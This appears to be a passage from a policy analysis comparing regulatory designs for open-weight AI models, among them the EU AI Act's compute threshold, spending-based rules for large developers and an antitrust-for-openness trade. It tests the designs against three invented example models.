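Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate an equally capable model trained with less compute, and it must update the thresholds when technology makes them obsolete. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. That will often be before training ends, which gives officials more warning than a report due on the day of release. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the extra duties apply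 unless the Commission agrees.

The ceiling's main weakness is that it relies on compute. The presumption would cover Meta's Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek's R1, although R1 was newer and came close to OpenAI's best public model in some fields. Officials can use their power to designate models to correct such mistakes, but only if they notice them, and with an open model they might not notice until after the release.

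CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, came into force on July 27, 2026. The amendment changed neither the 10^25 presumption nor the open-source exemption in Article 53. It banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if their developers intend this or fail to take reasonable precautions against it.

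The ban covers open models too. But the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that when people get around a system's safeguards, the developer's corrective measures need only be reasonable given how it released the system, and gives open-source release as an example. This limits the duty to what an open developer can still do after release, but the developer must still take precautions beforehand.

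The EU also has a clearer rule than the FRONTIER Act for people who modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. A start-up that adds 10^24 operations to a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 has used less than 1 percent of the original compute. It would have to use more than 4 × 10^25 before the duties applied, and even then it would only have to document its own changes. But the rule would not cover a dangerous model made with a small amount of fine-tuning.

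A US exemption wouldn't free American companies from the European duties. The Act applies to foreign developers that make a model available in the EU, including as a download, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. If Meta releases a model above the ceiling in the EU, it will have to prepare a technical file and evaluate the model. Meta could reuse much of that work for a similar American report, which would make the report cost less.

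To copy this structure, Congress would need two thresholds, one where ordinary reporting begins and a higher one where the exemption for open models ends. The FRONTIER Act has only one compute threshold, and an exemption below it would have no effect because developers there already have no duties under the Act.

### Rules for large developers, whatever they release

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. In their example, the rules would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year. Smaller developers would be exempt, and publishing weights would not change whether a developer is covered.

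They give several reasons for basing the threshold on spending rather than compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's proposed law, yet it outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming because it spent longer working on each question. A compute threshold would also require lawmakers to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing that generates artificial training data. A company's budget is easier to measure and less likely to become a poor guide within a year.

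Some dangers also come from how a company operates rather than from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. A report on one model's test results wouldn't reveal either problem.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties but don't recommend a particular set. The lightest is disclosure, and the heaviest resembles the supervision of nuclear power plants, with licences and continuous inspections. In between, a company might have to adopt a risk management plan, appoint a chief risk officer or hire independent auditors.

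One proposal is that companies could make disclosures at regular intervals, with an extra one before any major decision that might add substantial risk. Publishing the weights of a leading model would presumably count as such a decision. A company that releases dozens of small open models a year could cover them all in its regular disclosures instead of filing a separate report for each.

A company could try to stay below $1 billion by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

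They worry more that the rule would cover too few developers, and this is the design's main weakness for open weights. A budget of $1 billion would pay for seven training runs of 10^26 operations at about $140 million each, and a run of R1's size would cost about $5.6 million. Salaries and experiments add a lot to these figures, but a company could still publish a very capable model while spending far less than $1 billion a year.

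Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for what to do if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. They say strict limits on possessing or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favour investing in protection for critical infrastructure, which would help whoever published the model. But open weights are one of the main ways dangerous abilities could spread, so a regime that covered only large developers would leave out much of what worries opponents of an exemption.

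### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

The Manhattan Institute addresses a different problem, which is that American companies publish too few good open models. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security, including against Chinese theft and distillation of their models. In October 2026, the institute proposed that any laboratory using this protection should have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

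The laboratories have some reason to want this protection. Felstead (2025) explains that companies may avoid joint safety testing or sharing information about risks, even when doing so would help the public, because antitrust authorities might object. Competitors can break the law by agreeing to divide up a market or limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay a dangerous model could look like a limit on production.

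A participating laboratory would have to publish weights and submit them to a test. That is more than federal law now requires of any open developer, so this is not an exemption in the usual sense. Businesses would also know when to expect the next American model.

The two promises could conflict, however. A release has to be close to the frontier to win customers from Chinese models. An American release a year behind the best closed models would trail them by almost six times as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro did at its release. But the closer a model is to the frontier, the more likely it is to fail a serious risk evaluation. Businesses may wait a long time for a promised model if the evaluator is strict, and a laboratory with a deadline to meet will want a lenient evaluator.

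Congress would have to decide who chooses the evaluator, what counts as passing, and what happens to a laboratory's antitrust protection if its models repeatedly fail. It would also have to define "capable", because otherwise a laboratory could meet its commitment with a model too weak to be useful.

The trade's biggest gap as a safety measure is that it binds only companies that want the antitrust protection. A developer with no interest in cooperating with its competitors could publish whatever it liked.

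### Three models under the five designs

Three invented American models show how far the designs differ. Each has a permissive open-source licence.

- A university trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 2.1 × 10^23 operations. Its annual AI budget is $5 million, and the model is far behind the frontier.
- A large company trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25 operations. The company spends $8 billion a year on AI research and has accepted the antitrust trade. Its model is about as capable as the best one people can already download.
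- A start-up trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 operations. It spends $400 million a year. Thanks to a new training method, its model is better than every closed model, including at hacking.

The table treats the European thresholds as if Congress had adopted them.

| Design | University's model | Large company's model | Start-up's model |
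|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA's monitoring | Free to publish | Free to publish, perhaps after a test | Test before release if the criteria cover it; restriction only with strong evidence |
| Tiered release | Free to publish | Free to publish, or staged release | Limited access or no release |
| European-style ceiling | Copyright policy and training-data summary | All the systemic-risk duties | Copyright policy and training-data summary, unless officials designate the model |
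| Large developers only | No duties | The company's regular disclosures, and possibly audits | No duties |
| Antitrust trade | No duties | Independent evaluation, then a scheduled release | No duties |

The five designs would treat the university almost the same way. All of them would let it publish its model, and none would require more than two documents from it. People who oppose an exemption for powerful open models can therefore still support one for models like the university's.

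They differ most in how they treat the start-up. The European-style ceiling and the rules for large developers both put more duties on the company's model than on the start-up's, even though the company's model adds little to what attackers already have and the start-up's adds a lot. Compute and spending measure how much effort went into a model. They are useful because officials can check them before a model is tested, and because more effort usually produces a more capable model. That relationship doesn't hold for the start-up's model because of its new training method.

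If the large company had trained the leading model instead, all five designs would have given officials or evaluators some role, but they differ on whether anyone could have stopped the release. Tiered release would have allowed it. The antitrust trade would have too if the model failed its evaluation, though the company could have given up its antitrust protection and published anyway. NTIA's design would have allowed it only if the government had already decided that the danger was great enough. The European duties in the table would have required the company to assess and reduce the risks, and disclosure rules for large developers would only have required it to tell officials about them.

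NTIA's design works especially poorly when an open model is ahead of the closed ones, whoever trains it. The agency planned to watch closed models for early warning, but no closed model can yet do what the start-up's model can. Officials would therefore have no lead time to make policy, and would learn of the danger either from a test before release or after the public could download the model. If they used compute to decide which models to test, they might not test this one.

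Supporters of tiered release would disagree about the large company's model. Someone who compared it with models already available for download would probably let the company publish it, since an attacker would gain little. Özcan and colleagues want evidence that a release is safe, and the existence of a similar public model doesn't provide that. The better view depends on the baseline and on whether the government could also have stopped the earlier releases.

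Ball and Ramakrishnan mention mixed rules that would cover a developer if it spent enough or trained a large enough model. A rule set at $1 billion or 10^26 operations would not cover the start-up, which is below both thresholds. To cover it, officials would need to test models that don't look especially large or expensive.

They could do this with a much lower compute line that triggers only a short screening test. A line at 2 × 10^24 would cover models the size of gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 and R1. By the same arithmetic, a training run of that size costs about $2.8 million, so an assumed $50,000 screening test would add less than 2 percent. The university's model is about a tenth of that size and would need no test. The start-up's model would need one, and officials could base any restriction on the result instead of on the model's size or the developer's budget.

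The lower threshold would cover more developers each year as computing got cheaper, so Congress would have to let officials raise it. A better training method could also produce a dangerous model that fell below the threshold. Officials would then need a power like the Commission's to designate a model regardless of compute, and they would have to use it before the developer published the weights.
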